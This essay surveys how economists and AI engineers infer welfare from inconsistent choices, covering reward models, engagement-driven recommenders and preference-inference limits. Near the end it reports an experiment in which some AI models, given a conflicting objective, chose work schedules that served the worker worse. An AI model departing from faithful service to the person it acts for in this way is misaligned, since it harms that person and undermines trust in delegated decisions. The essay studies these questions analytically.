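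Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows the choice is up to him, but still intends to have the cake. These attitudes don't fit together. He could fix this by switching his intention from cake to fruit, or by giving up the intention to stay healthy. Each is a single change, so the smallest-change rule may not favor either.

An economist might break the tie by reasoning that health is generally good for people, and so choose the version of Joe who keeps his intention to stay healthy. This makes sense if preferences are evidence about welfare, as Hausman believes, because they can be combined with other evidence, but not if welfare consists only of satisfying preferences. So although the coherence account avoids the inner agent, its answer in a case like Joe's comes partly from a general belief about what is good for people.

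In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends theories that equate welfare with satisfying informed preferences. The objections he addresses include one about the inner rational agent.

Another response is to accept that true preferences sometimes depend on context, and to ask in each case why context affected the choice. If Joe takes the cake because a pillar hides the fruit, correcting his choice respects what he wants. If he sees both, likes both and chooses based on the display, his choice isn't a mistake that needs correcting. A cafeteria director who wants to help him would have to find out which explanation is true before she moves the cake.

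### The impossibility result

In *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) use four conditions to state the conflict precisely. They use "context" for what other economists call a frame.

1. Normative individualism: one option can be better for Joe than another only if he chooses it over the other under at least one frame, and it must be better if he chooses it under every frame.
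2. Choice context-independence: Joe makes the same choices under every frame.
3. Normative context-independence: the ranking that measures Joe's welfare is the same under every frame.
4. Consumer sovereignty: under each frame, the better option for Joe is the one he chooses there.

Standard welfare economics satisfies all four. If Joe always chooses fruit over cake, individualism implies that fruit is better for him under every frame, so his welfare ranking stays the same across frames and always matches his choices.

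But when Joe's choice depends on the display, consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him when cake is at the front and that fruit is better for him when fruit is at the front. Normative context-independence allows only one of these rankings, so the two conditions can't both hold. Individualism allows either ranking, because Joe chooses each food at least once.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* concludes that purification needs normative context-independence, which is hard to justify for someone whose behavior depends on context. Finding a general strategy for inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices may therefore be impossible.

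The proof assumes that the welfare ranking is complete. An economist who leaves cake and fruit unranked can use the same incomplete ranking under both displays. P* does this, but it leaves the director without advice. The result is most damaging to economists who want a complete ranking and also want to say that they are only respecting people's choices.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use the conditions to compare several approaches. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross estimate people's attitudes to risk from simple laboratory choices and use the estimates to judge decisions such as which insurance to buy. Sugden judges the opportunities people have instead of what they pick. Kahneman's "experienced utility" is based on how people feel.

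| Approach | Normative individualism | Same welfare ranking under every frame | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Yes | Yes, among unambiguous choices | Yes, among unambiguous choices |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Yes, at least in intention | Yes | No |
| Harrison and Ross | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sugden | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kahneman | No | Yes | No |

*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025) argues that individualism is probably the most important value to keep, and that defining welfare in advance may violate it. The paper proposes "consumer autonomy," a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that allows for errors. Economists who adopt it still have to decide what counts as an error.

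### Preferences formed at the moment of choice

Bernheim agrees that hidden preferences are a fiction. He points out that he may at once be troubled by a financial setback, happy about his work and irritated by a mosquito bite, yet have no overall sense of how well off he is. He weighs these things against each other only when he has to make a choice or answer a question. Psychologists call this constructed preference. If he weighs them in much the same way each time, his choices will look as if they come from a stable ranking.

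Bernheim argues that choices should count for more than survey answers, even if people construct both on the spot, because the two serve different purposes. When Norma chooses lunch, she weighs her options to select the one that is best for her. An economist who advises a government is also trying to help select what is best for her. When Norma answers a survey, she is instead trying to find words that fit the question.

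*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) uses Bernheim's view to defend Bernheim's framework against Sugden. Thoma begins with a dilemma for anyone who believes in hidden preferences. If these preferences are real mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgment, as a weak-willed person does. That is implausible for someone who calmly picks A and D in Allais's example. If they are only the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't make reading a waste of time for the rest of us.

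Thoma's solution is to base welfare on people's more basic desires, such as Joe's desires for pleasure and health. Joe forms a preference between cake and fruit by combining these desires, which may be too vague to favor either food. In that case, his inconsistent choices show two acceptable ways of combining them, and it is indeterminate which food is better for him. If he always chose fruit over a stale sandwich, that would be evidence that his desires clearly favor the fruit. P* therefore makes sense without an inner agent. It ranks two options when his choices suggest that his desires are definite enough to rank them.

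Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that economists usually model people's attitudes as precise when they are often vague. An economist who fills in the gaps in Joe's ranking may overrule a choice that wasn't against Joe's interests.

Bernheim's framework therefore doesn't need the hidden ranking that Infante and colleagues object to. But part of their criticism still applies when an economist decides which choices to accept. If a pillar hid the fruit, she can exclude Joe's choice as a characterization failure. The case is harder if Joe saw the fruit and knows that it is healthier, but didn't think about his health at the counter. Perhaps he failed to use what he knew, or just gave health less weight at that moment.

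Reminding him about his health won't easily show which explanation is right. If he switches to fruit, the reminder may have corrected an oversight, or it may have drawn his attention to health just as the display drew it to cake. An economist who excludes his original choice is deciding how much attention he should pay to health, and Infante and colleagues argue that this question can't be answered by psychology.

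The problem is still smaller for Bernheim than for someone who wants to purify every choice and so has to rank the two foods in every case. Bernheim can leave them unranked when there is no evidence of a misunderstanding.

Thoma raises a different worry about her own defense, which allows economists to correct people's mistakes about how to get what they want, but not their views about what to want. If respecting Joe's freedom means deferring to him even when he is wrong about what is good for him, it isn't obvious why economists should stop deferring when he is wrong about how to get what he wants.

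### Judging opportunities instead of choices

Sugden's alternative is the opportunity criterion, which ranks sets of options instead of the options themselves. Under this criterion, a change benefits a person if she can still have everything she could have before, and something more.

Suppose the price of coffee falls from $3.50 to $2.50 and nothing else changes. Norma can still afford everything she could before, and more. Her opportunities have grown, even if a number someone mentions to her beforehand influences how many cups she buys. The economist doesn't need to know what she prefers or whether she is consistent to conclude this. Sugden treats her as responsible for all her actions, past and future, including those she would now like to be different.

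Sugden also addresses his advice to citizens, whereas most welfare economists write as if they were advising a benevolent planner. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want the government to respect those choices.

The criterion compares two sets only when one contains the other. Suppose the government taxes coffee and uses the money to make cake cheaper. Norma can now afford some combinations she couldn't before, but can no longer afford some that she could before, so the criterion can't show whether she has gained. It also can't guide the cafeteria director, because moving the cake doesn't change what Joe can have.

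Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add that the criterion offers no clear way to tell skillful marketing from manipulation. A baker who puts her best desserts in the window seems harmless, but a supermarket that uses scents to change customers' moods may not be. The criterion also doesn't address the drug user who says he can't control himself. Removing the health plans that cost employees more whatever happened to their health would seem to count as a loss of opportunity, even though employees lost money by choosing them.

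Sugden can reply that he never set out to measure how well people's lives go. That position is consistent, but it leaves many questions in welfare economics unanswered. Thoma argues that Sugden's criticism of purification doesn't force economists to accept this, because at least one method of ranking the options themselves survives it.

### Measuring feelings instead

Choices are only indirect evidence of how people's lives feel to them. In 1997, Kahneman, Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished decision utility from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain a person actually feels. In 1999, Kahneman proposed a measure of "objective happiness" that follows rules set by an outside observer. He thought governments should pursue policies that give people more good experiences and fewer bad ones, even if people don't describe themselves as happier as a result.

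Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that this leaves it entirely to the economist to define a person's welfare. They cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people a lifetime of pleasant experiences. Nozick thought we would have good reasons not to plug in, partly because we want to do things and not just experience doing them.

Bernheim points out that the method records how a person feels at each moment but doesn't show how to combine those moments. Suppose Norman's phone asks him how he feels three times a day. He answers 6, 6 and 6 on Monday and 3, 6 and 9 on Tuesday, so both days total 18. Tuesday was better if he cares most about how a day ends, but Monday was better if he would rather avoid a bad morning. Bernheim can't see how to find out which matters more to Norman without asking what he would choose.

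Asking people about their life as a whole avoids having to add up moments, but the answers depend on how people understand the words in the question. Norma might say at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but choose soda because she has to drive home. Her idea of happiness leaves out the drive, which affected her choice. If asked about "life satisfaction" instead, she may consider more of what matters to her but still not weigh each part as she would in a decision.

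People may also report being happier than they are. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, though such ratings were common for times in the past. They also asked one group how happy they would feel after a bad event, and another group how happy they would *say* they were. The second group gave significantly higher numbers. These preliminary findings suggest that people know such answers tend to be too cheerful.

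Bernheim's most serious practical objection is to the scale on which people report their happiness. Most people expect a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen, would make them extremely unhappy. Yet patients who have had one report being about as happy as everyone else.

Suppose a patient rates his happiness at 5 both before an operation and a year later. If 5 means the same thing each time, he has adapted completely. But if he uses 5 to mean "normal for me," and his normal has become worse, then he is less happy than he was. His answers fit both explanations, and even perfect survey data couldn't distinguish them without a further assumption about how people use the scale.

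Many colostomy patients would pay large sums to reverse the operation, which leads Bernheim to think that their happiness ratings fail to capture a real loss. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. Kahneman found that people tend to exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, and a patient deciding what to pay for a reversal is thinking about his colostomy, so his offer could overstate the loss.

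### Using surveys to predict choices

Bernheim still wants economists to use survey answers, but to predict what people would choose when nobody can observe the choice. For example, people rarely face a choice that measurably affects the risk of an oil spill. An economist may be able to estimate what people would pay for a cleaner environment by comparing reported well-being across places with different incomes and environmental conditions.

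Surveys can also help when people misunderstand what they are choosing. If home buyers underestimate how unpleasant a long commute will be, reports from people who already make that commute could help predict where the buyers would choose to live if they knew what it was like.

This makes it less important to find the perfect survey question. Someone who treats survey answers as a direct measure of welfare has to choose between asking about "happiness" and "life satisfaction", but someone who is predicting choices can use both, along with other evidence such as facial expressions or heart rate, and keep whatever improves the prediction. Bernheim cites experimental evidence that combining measures this way is much more accurate than taking reported well-being at face value.

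But a prediction has to specify the frame. Even if a model perfectly predicts that Joe will take the cake from one display and the fruit from another, the economist still needs a reason to favor one of those choices.

### Can an informed choice still be bad for someone?

Sunstein thinks that even well-informed choices can fail to serve people's welfare. For example, a person might knowingly choose something that leads to serious illness or an early death and get far too little in return. He would therefore presume in favor of people's choices about their own lives when those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias, but would let evidence about their welfare overturn that presumption.

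Hausman also denies that welfare consists of getting what one prefers. A woman may knowingly give up something she needs in order to help a stranger. She gets what she prefers, but that doesn't mean she is better off.

Bernheim would reply, as with the well-informed soda drinker, that an economist has no objective basis for overruling the choice. This reply is strong when the benefits and harms are at all close, as with an occasional slice of cake. It is weaker for a smoker who understands the risks, expects to lose ten years of life, and says he barely enjoys smoking. An economist who doubts that the choice is good for the smoker can cite the smoker's own description of what he gets from it.

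## Can an AI system treat a model that predicts choices as a model of what people value?

An economist who doubts that smoking is good for a smoker can talk to him about it, but many AI systems have only a record of what people clicked on or which of two answers they picked. Engineers fit a model to that record and use it to decide what millions of people see. This is a descriptive model, which predicts what people will choose. To serve people well, the system needs a value model, which describes what is good for them or what they value.

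### How a prediction becomes a goal

Companies often train chatbots by asking people to compare two answers to the same question. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict which answers people pick. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the usual formula:

probability of picking A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

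If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should pick A about 73 percent of the time. This prediction comes from the logit formula, which economists use for choices that vary. Once the scores fit the choices people made, engineers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for writing too differently from before.

Recommender systems learn from clicks, likes and viewing time to predict which items a person will engage with, and they show her those items first.

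Turning the score into a goal requires the further assumption that whatever makes a person more likely to choose something also makes it better for her. Engineers can't test this assumption by checking the model's predictions against choices left out of its training data, because the predictions are the same whether or not the assumption is true.

Suppose a news app predicts Norma's clicks from a story's content, its position and the wording of its headline. The app starts from −3 and adds a score for the content, plus 1 point if the story is at the top of the feed and 1.5 points if the headline is alarming. The logit formula converts the total into the chance of a click, which is 50 percent when the total is 0.

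| Story | Content score | Alarming headline | Chance of a click at the top | Value if the wording effect is a bias | Value if it is a taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge repairs | 2.0 | No | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gardening tips | 1.4 | No | 35% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Flu cases | 1.0 | Yes | 62% | 1.0 | 2.5 |

A story's position is a frame because the story is the same wherever it appears. The wording is harder to classify. The flu story should come last if an alarming headline only attracts Norma's attention, but first if she enjoys the drama. Both readings predict the same clicks from every feed the app could show her. The app could measure the 1.5 points exactly by varying the headlines at random, but it still couldn't determine which reading is right, just as the cafeteria diner's choices couldn't show whether s or u was her utility.

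The difference matters more if the app can also rewrite headlines. On the taste reading, the app should make all three headlines alarming, because this adds 1.5 points of value to each story that didn't already have an alarming one. On the bias reading, the new headlines bring more clicks but don't benefit Norma.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They explain behavior with a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

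Any reward function then fits Norma's behavior, because someone can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and does what Norma does.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the shortest program that predicts Norma's behavior has 10,000 characters. Any combination of a planner and a reward also predicts her behavior, once someone runs the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than that. But these absurd explanations are barely longer:

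- Norma values nothing and acts out of blind habit.
- At every moment, the only thing she values is doing exactly what she does.
- At every moment, the only thing she wants to avoid is what she does, and she always does it.

Each absurd explanation needs only a line or two on top of the original 10,000 characters. A sensible explanation also has to include where Norma goes wrong and by how much, such as how far an anchor shifts what she would pay for chocolate and for wine. If that takes another 2,000 characters, a preference for simplicity favors the absurd explanations.

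Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. They point out, for example, that people disagree about which choices are rational, so a sensible explanation must contain information that isn't in the behavior. Another of their results doesn't depend on this step. Suppose we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two changes cancel out, so the program predicts the same behavior from Norma and is hardly any longer. We therefore can't even tell from simplicity whether she wants to be healthy or ill.

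The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could express the sensible explanation in a single character. The results apply to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few characters.

People work out what others want, and they often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, which they didn't learn from behavior alone. So an AI system isn't bound to fail at this task, but engineers have to give it such assumptions. They can't defend those assumptions by showing that the system predicts choices well.

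Looking at how someone decides may help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls a bet from Bob, who seems very confident. She may want to win his money and call because her hand is strong. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. A record of her reasoning could distinguish these explanations, but only if the observer knew which parts of it referred to the cards and which to Bob.

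### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behavior, usually by assuming that people choose better options more often and make random errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which links the field to economists' models of choice over time, notes that many rewards can produce the same behavior even under this assumption. Observing a person in enough different environments would remove most of that ambiguity if the person were perfectly rational, but it doesn't help when the person's errors are unknown.

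*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models specific errors that people make when choosing. It gives the example of a man who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still miss what he values.

Their program uses a simulated person's route to lunch to calculate the probability of many possible combinations of tastes, false beliefs and present bias. In one case the person eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A model without present bias infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The full model gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the cafe, because on the way there she took a longer route that avoided passing close to a donut store.

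Of 50 people who judged the same three lunches, 54 percent agreed with the model. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that most people would agree. The detour also has other explanations. When judges saw it without any earlier information about the person, false beliefs were a more popular explanation than self-control. For example, she might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

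The model's conclusion also depends on judging her by the long-run criterion, so someone who trusts her preferences at the door of the donut store could accept all the model's predictions and still reject its conclusion.

Later work has tried other assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to biases in what people notice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting behavior on tasks where the rewards are known, so that a system can learn how people's behavior relates to their rewards and then infer unknown rewards on other tasks. This works if people make the same kinds of errors on both sets of tasks. Economists who compared gambles with similar tasks that had a right answer found that such a match can be misleading.

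In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues recommend assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. That assumption would make it implausible that Norma always does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. It also has the weakness that appeared with sales taxes, because almost any mistake can be explained as sensible by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort.

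### When more engagement leaves people worse off

A platform that mistakes engagement for value can harm its users even if it has no interest in profit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been fine.

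In their model, an impulsive self and a thoughtful self share control of a user's scrolling. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is some chance that the thoughtful self will get nothing more from the session.

Suppose each item is worth 3 units to Norma's thoughtful self until she has had enough, and each item takes time worth 1 unit. If she has an 80 percent chance of still wanting more after each item, she sees 5 worthwhile items on average. If half of all items tempt her impulsive self, she then sees 1 further item on average before she manages to leave. The worthwhile items give her 15 units and all 6 items take time worth 6, so her net benefit is 9.

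| Feed | Chance she still wants more | Share of tempting items | Worthwhile items | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More worthwhile | 90% | 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| More tempting | 80% | 90% | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more tempting | 80% | 95% | 5 | 19 | 24 | −9 |

The first two changes both increase engagement. A platform that judges them by session length would choose the more tempting feed, which is worth far less to her. With the last feed, she would scroll longest if she opened the app, but her thoughtful self foresees this and stays away. The platform's engagement figures therefore rise until she suddenly quits.

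Kleinberg and colleagues count only the thoughtful self's benefit as welfare, a standard similar to the long-run criterion. Under that standard, a platform needs evidence besides engagement to tell a worthwhile feed from a tempting one. The time limits that people set for themselves in the phone-use experiments are one possible source of that evidence.

### Copying a bias or respecting a value?

Some engineers build a model of human bias into training on purpose. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people gamble, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues start from a version in which a typical person gives a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain. That person would turn down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, although the bet pays $50 on average.

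Suppose a woman turns down a bet that could lose her $100. An AI assistant that managed her money could turn it down too, but her refusal alone doesn't show whether the assistant would be respecting her values or copying a bias. It would be respecting her values if losing $100 would hurt her as much as her refusal suggests, and copying a bias if she would soon forget the loss and only overreacts to the thought of it.

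Ethayarajh and colleagues use a curve based on prospect theory to train language models on answers that people have marked as good or bad. On one test of mathematical reasoning, replacing a standard method with theirs raised a model's score from 40.0 to 53.5 percent. But this doesn't show that the method captures what people value. The method gives gains and losses equal weight by default, and the researchers recommend leaning slightly toward gains because this usually improved test results. They also say that the curve for how people judge text almost certainly differs from the one for money gambles. One explanation they offer for the method's success is that it reduces the influence of mislabeled examples, which is unrelated to loss aversion.

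One of their theorems implies that comparisons between a chatbot's answers can show which answer people prefer without showing whether either one makes them better off. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of −1 and −2, because only the difference between the scores matters. If a score of zero means that an answer is neither better nor worse than no answer, then both answers help in the first case and both do harm in the second.

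### Should preferences be the target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that outside narrow tasks, AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. People construct preferences from values such as health or honesty, and these values don't always determine a preference. Someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy where she risks poverty or move to a secure country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal.

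People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge something limited, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. A score fitted to these ratings may work for help with groceries or homework, where people readily trade quality against cost. It is a poor guide for an assistant that helps someone with many parts of her life over several years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by such an assistant to negotiate the standards it must meet to be a good one.

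*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their interactions with an AI system. If months of alarming headlines make Norma anxious and she starts asking for more of them, the app can satisfy her preferences perfectly because it helped to create them. It would then score as high on preference satisfaction as an app that served her well.

These are strong objections to using one score for everything. But any plausible standard for a good assistant would require it to help Norma with what matters to her, so the assistant still needs evidence about what that is. The standard can also limit how the assistant uses that evidence, for example by forbidding it to steer her toward requests that are easy to satisfy.

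### Leaving out suspect choices

Engineers building a news app can use Bernheim's test for mistakes to decide which clicks to train on. If a headline misdescribes a story and readers leave within seconds, they probably misunderstood what they were choosing, so the engineers can exclude those clicks.

But the app then learns from less data, and the remaining clicks may come from different readers or kinds of stories, so it has to extrapolate, like an economist who infers what passive workers want from the choices of those who ignore the default. The test also doesn't help with a headline that is alarming but accurate, because Norma knows what she will get when she clicks.

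Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions people made after longer deliberation. That would keep more of the data, but a long pause can also mean that someone was confused.

### Acting only where choices agree

Under P*, the app should rank two stories only when Norma's choices between them never conflict. Clicks are too noisy for this. She will sometimes open the gardening story instead of the one about the bridge, and one such click leaves the two unranked. Engineers would have to ignore rare clicks, which means treating them as errors.

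They could instead act only on conclusions that hold under every plausible reading of the data. The bridge story ranks above the gardening story whether the effect of alarming wording reflects a bias or a taste, so the app can safely put it higher. It can't place the flu story without deciding between the two readings. The drawback of this approach is that the app often can't give advice.

In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) measured what a more cautious recommender gains by withholding advice. They simulated 250 travelers choosing where to go after work. One version of the recommender suggests a place only if the trip is at least 60 percent likely to be worth the time and money. Another suggests a place only if the traveler is unlikely to miss out on somewhere much better.

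| Recommender | Suggestions withheld | Average net benefit of a trip | Travelers worse off than with their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33% | 0.089 | 39.7% |
| Trip probably worth it | 62% | 0.231 | 32.2% |
| Low expected regret | 45% | 0.242 | 31.3% |
| Knows everyone's tastes | 41% | 0.377 | 27.8% |

The cautious versions close about half of the gap in average benefit between the standard recommender and the one that knows everyone's tastes. Too much caution removes this advantage, because a recommender that requires 90 percent confidence never suggests anything.

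The researchers wrote each simulated traveler's welfare into the program, so they could check whether a suggestion helped. A real recommender doesn't have that information. The simulation is evidence that withholding advice can help a system with a rough value model, but it doesn't show how to get a value model from people whose choices are biased.

### Asking under better conditions

An AI system can also ask people questions or change the options they face. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that watching people's actions may not be enough to detect a bias. Suppose a diner remembers 40 percent of bad meals as good ones. If a restaurant serves good meals half the time, she will think it serves them 70 percent of the time. She chooses restaurants exactly as an unbiased diner would in a city where every restaurant really was as good as she remembers.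 If the system sees only where she eats, it can't tell her apart from that unbiased diner.

They show that an intervention can solve the problem for confirmation bias, which leads people to discount evidence against what they already believe. If the system makes a favorite option fail several times in a row, an unbiased person will give up on it, but a person with strong confirmation bias and a firm enough belief will keep choosing it.

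One drawback of this test is that the system deliberately gives people bad outcomes. The test also doesn't work for every bias. Someone who overlooks some good meals but notices every bad one will respond to the bad meals just as an unbiased person does. Even when the test detects a bias, it doesn't show what the person would choose without it.

Asking the user a question can be easier and more informative. After Norma reads the flu story, the app could ask what she had expected from the headline. If she thought the outbreak was in her own town and says she would otherwise have skipped the story, her click was a mistake by Bernheim's test. But frequent questions are a nuisance, and their wording can influence the answers. The app would have to ask about a small sample of clicks, and the answers might not apply to the rest.

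### When an AI agent makes the choice

As people delegate more decisions to AI agents, software will make a growing share of the choices on record. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies how this affects the economics of taxation.

Suppose an AI agent decides how many hours Norma works, and it responds to a tax increase by cutting two hours from her week. Each hour paid her $18 after tax. If she had chosen her own hours, a small cut would hardly matter to her, just as an attentive shopper loses little by buying slightly less. But the agent may have been making her work too much or too little. If she would need $22 to make up for the effort of each of those two hours, the cut itself makes her $8 better off. If she would need only $14, it makes her $8 worse off.

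The government sees the same fall in income in both cases. Zhang and colleagues show that the government can narrow the range if it knows more about how the agent decides. For example, if it knows from records that the effort was worth between $20 and $22 an hour, the cut makes Norma between $4 and $8 better off.

They also compared five AI models in 4,500 runs of a task in which the models chose work schedules. When told to serve the worker faithfully, the models picked the schedule with the highest welfare score every time. When the instructions included a conflicting objective, Claude mostly kept to the highest-scoring schedule, GLM mostly chose lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly chose higher incomes, and Qwen often moved in both directions.

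The models achieved the perfect result only when the researchers displayed a welfare score beside each schedule. Their rankings agreed with the score much less when they got a formula for it instead, and hardly at all when they got only the underlying facts. So the experiment shows that these models can follow a value model that someone else supplies, but not that they can work out what is good for a worker. It also gives an economist a reason to exclude delegated choices from the welfare-relevant domain unless she knows how the agent made them.

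### Instructions as evidence

A person can also tell an AI system what she wants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that, within limits OpenAI sets, the company's models should serve what people value and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new guidance also explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences.

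Instructions have an advantage over clicks because Norma can use them to correct what a system would infer from her behavior. For example, she can ask an assistant to leave out alarming news even though she always reads it. Her instruction may also deserve deference because it is her life, whether or not she is right about what is good for her. The case for deferring to a click is weaker, since she may never have meant it as a decision about what to see in the future.

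But giving an instruction is also a choice, and it can depend on the frame. Suppose that in the morning Norma asks for no alarming news, and then, lying awake at night, she asks for the latest on the flu. Both instructions are clear, but following the later one favors her nighttime self over her morning self, and holding her to the earlier one does the reverse.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Norma's two requests are a difficult case. The assistant could remind her at night of what she asked for in the morning, and then do as she says. If she had forgotten, the reminder takes a few seconds and corrects a mistake. If she remembers and still wants the news, there is no mistake to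 correct, and by following her latest instruction the assistant decides which self has authority.
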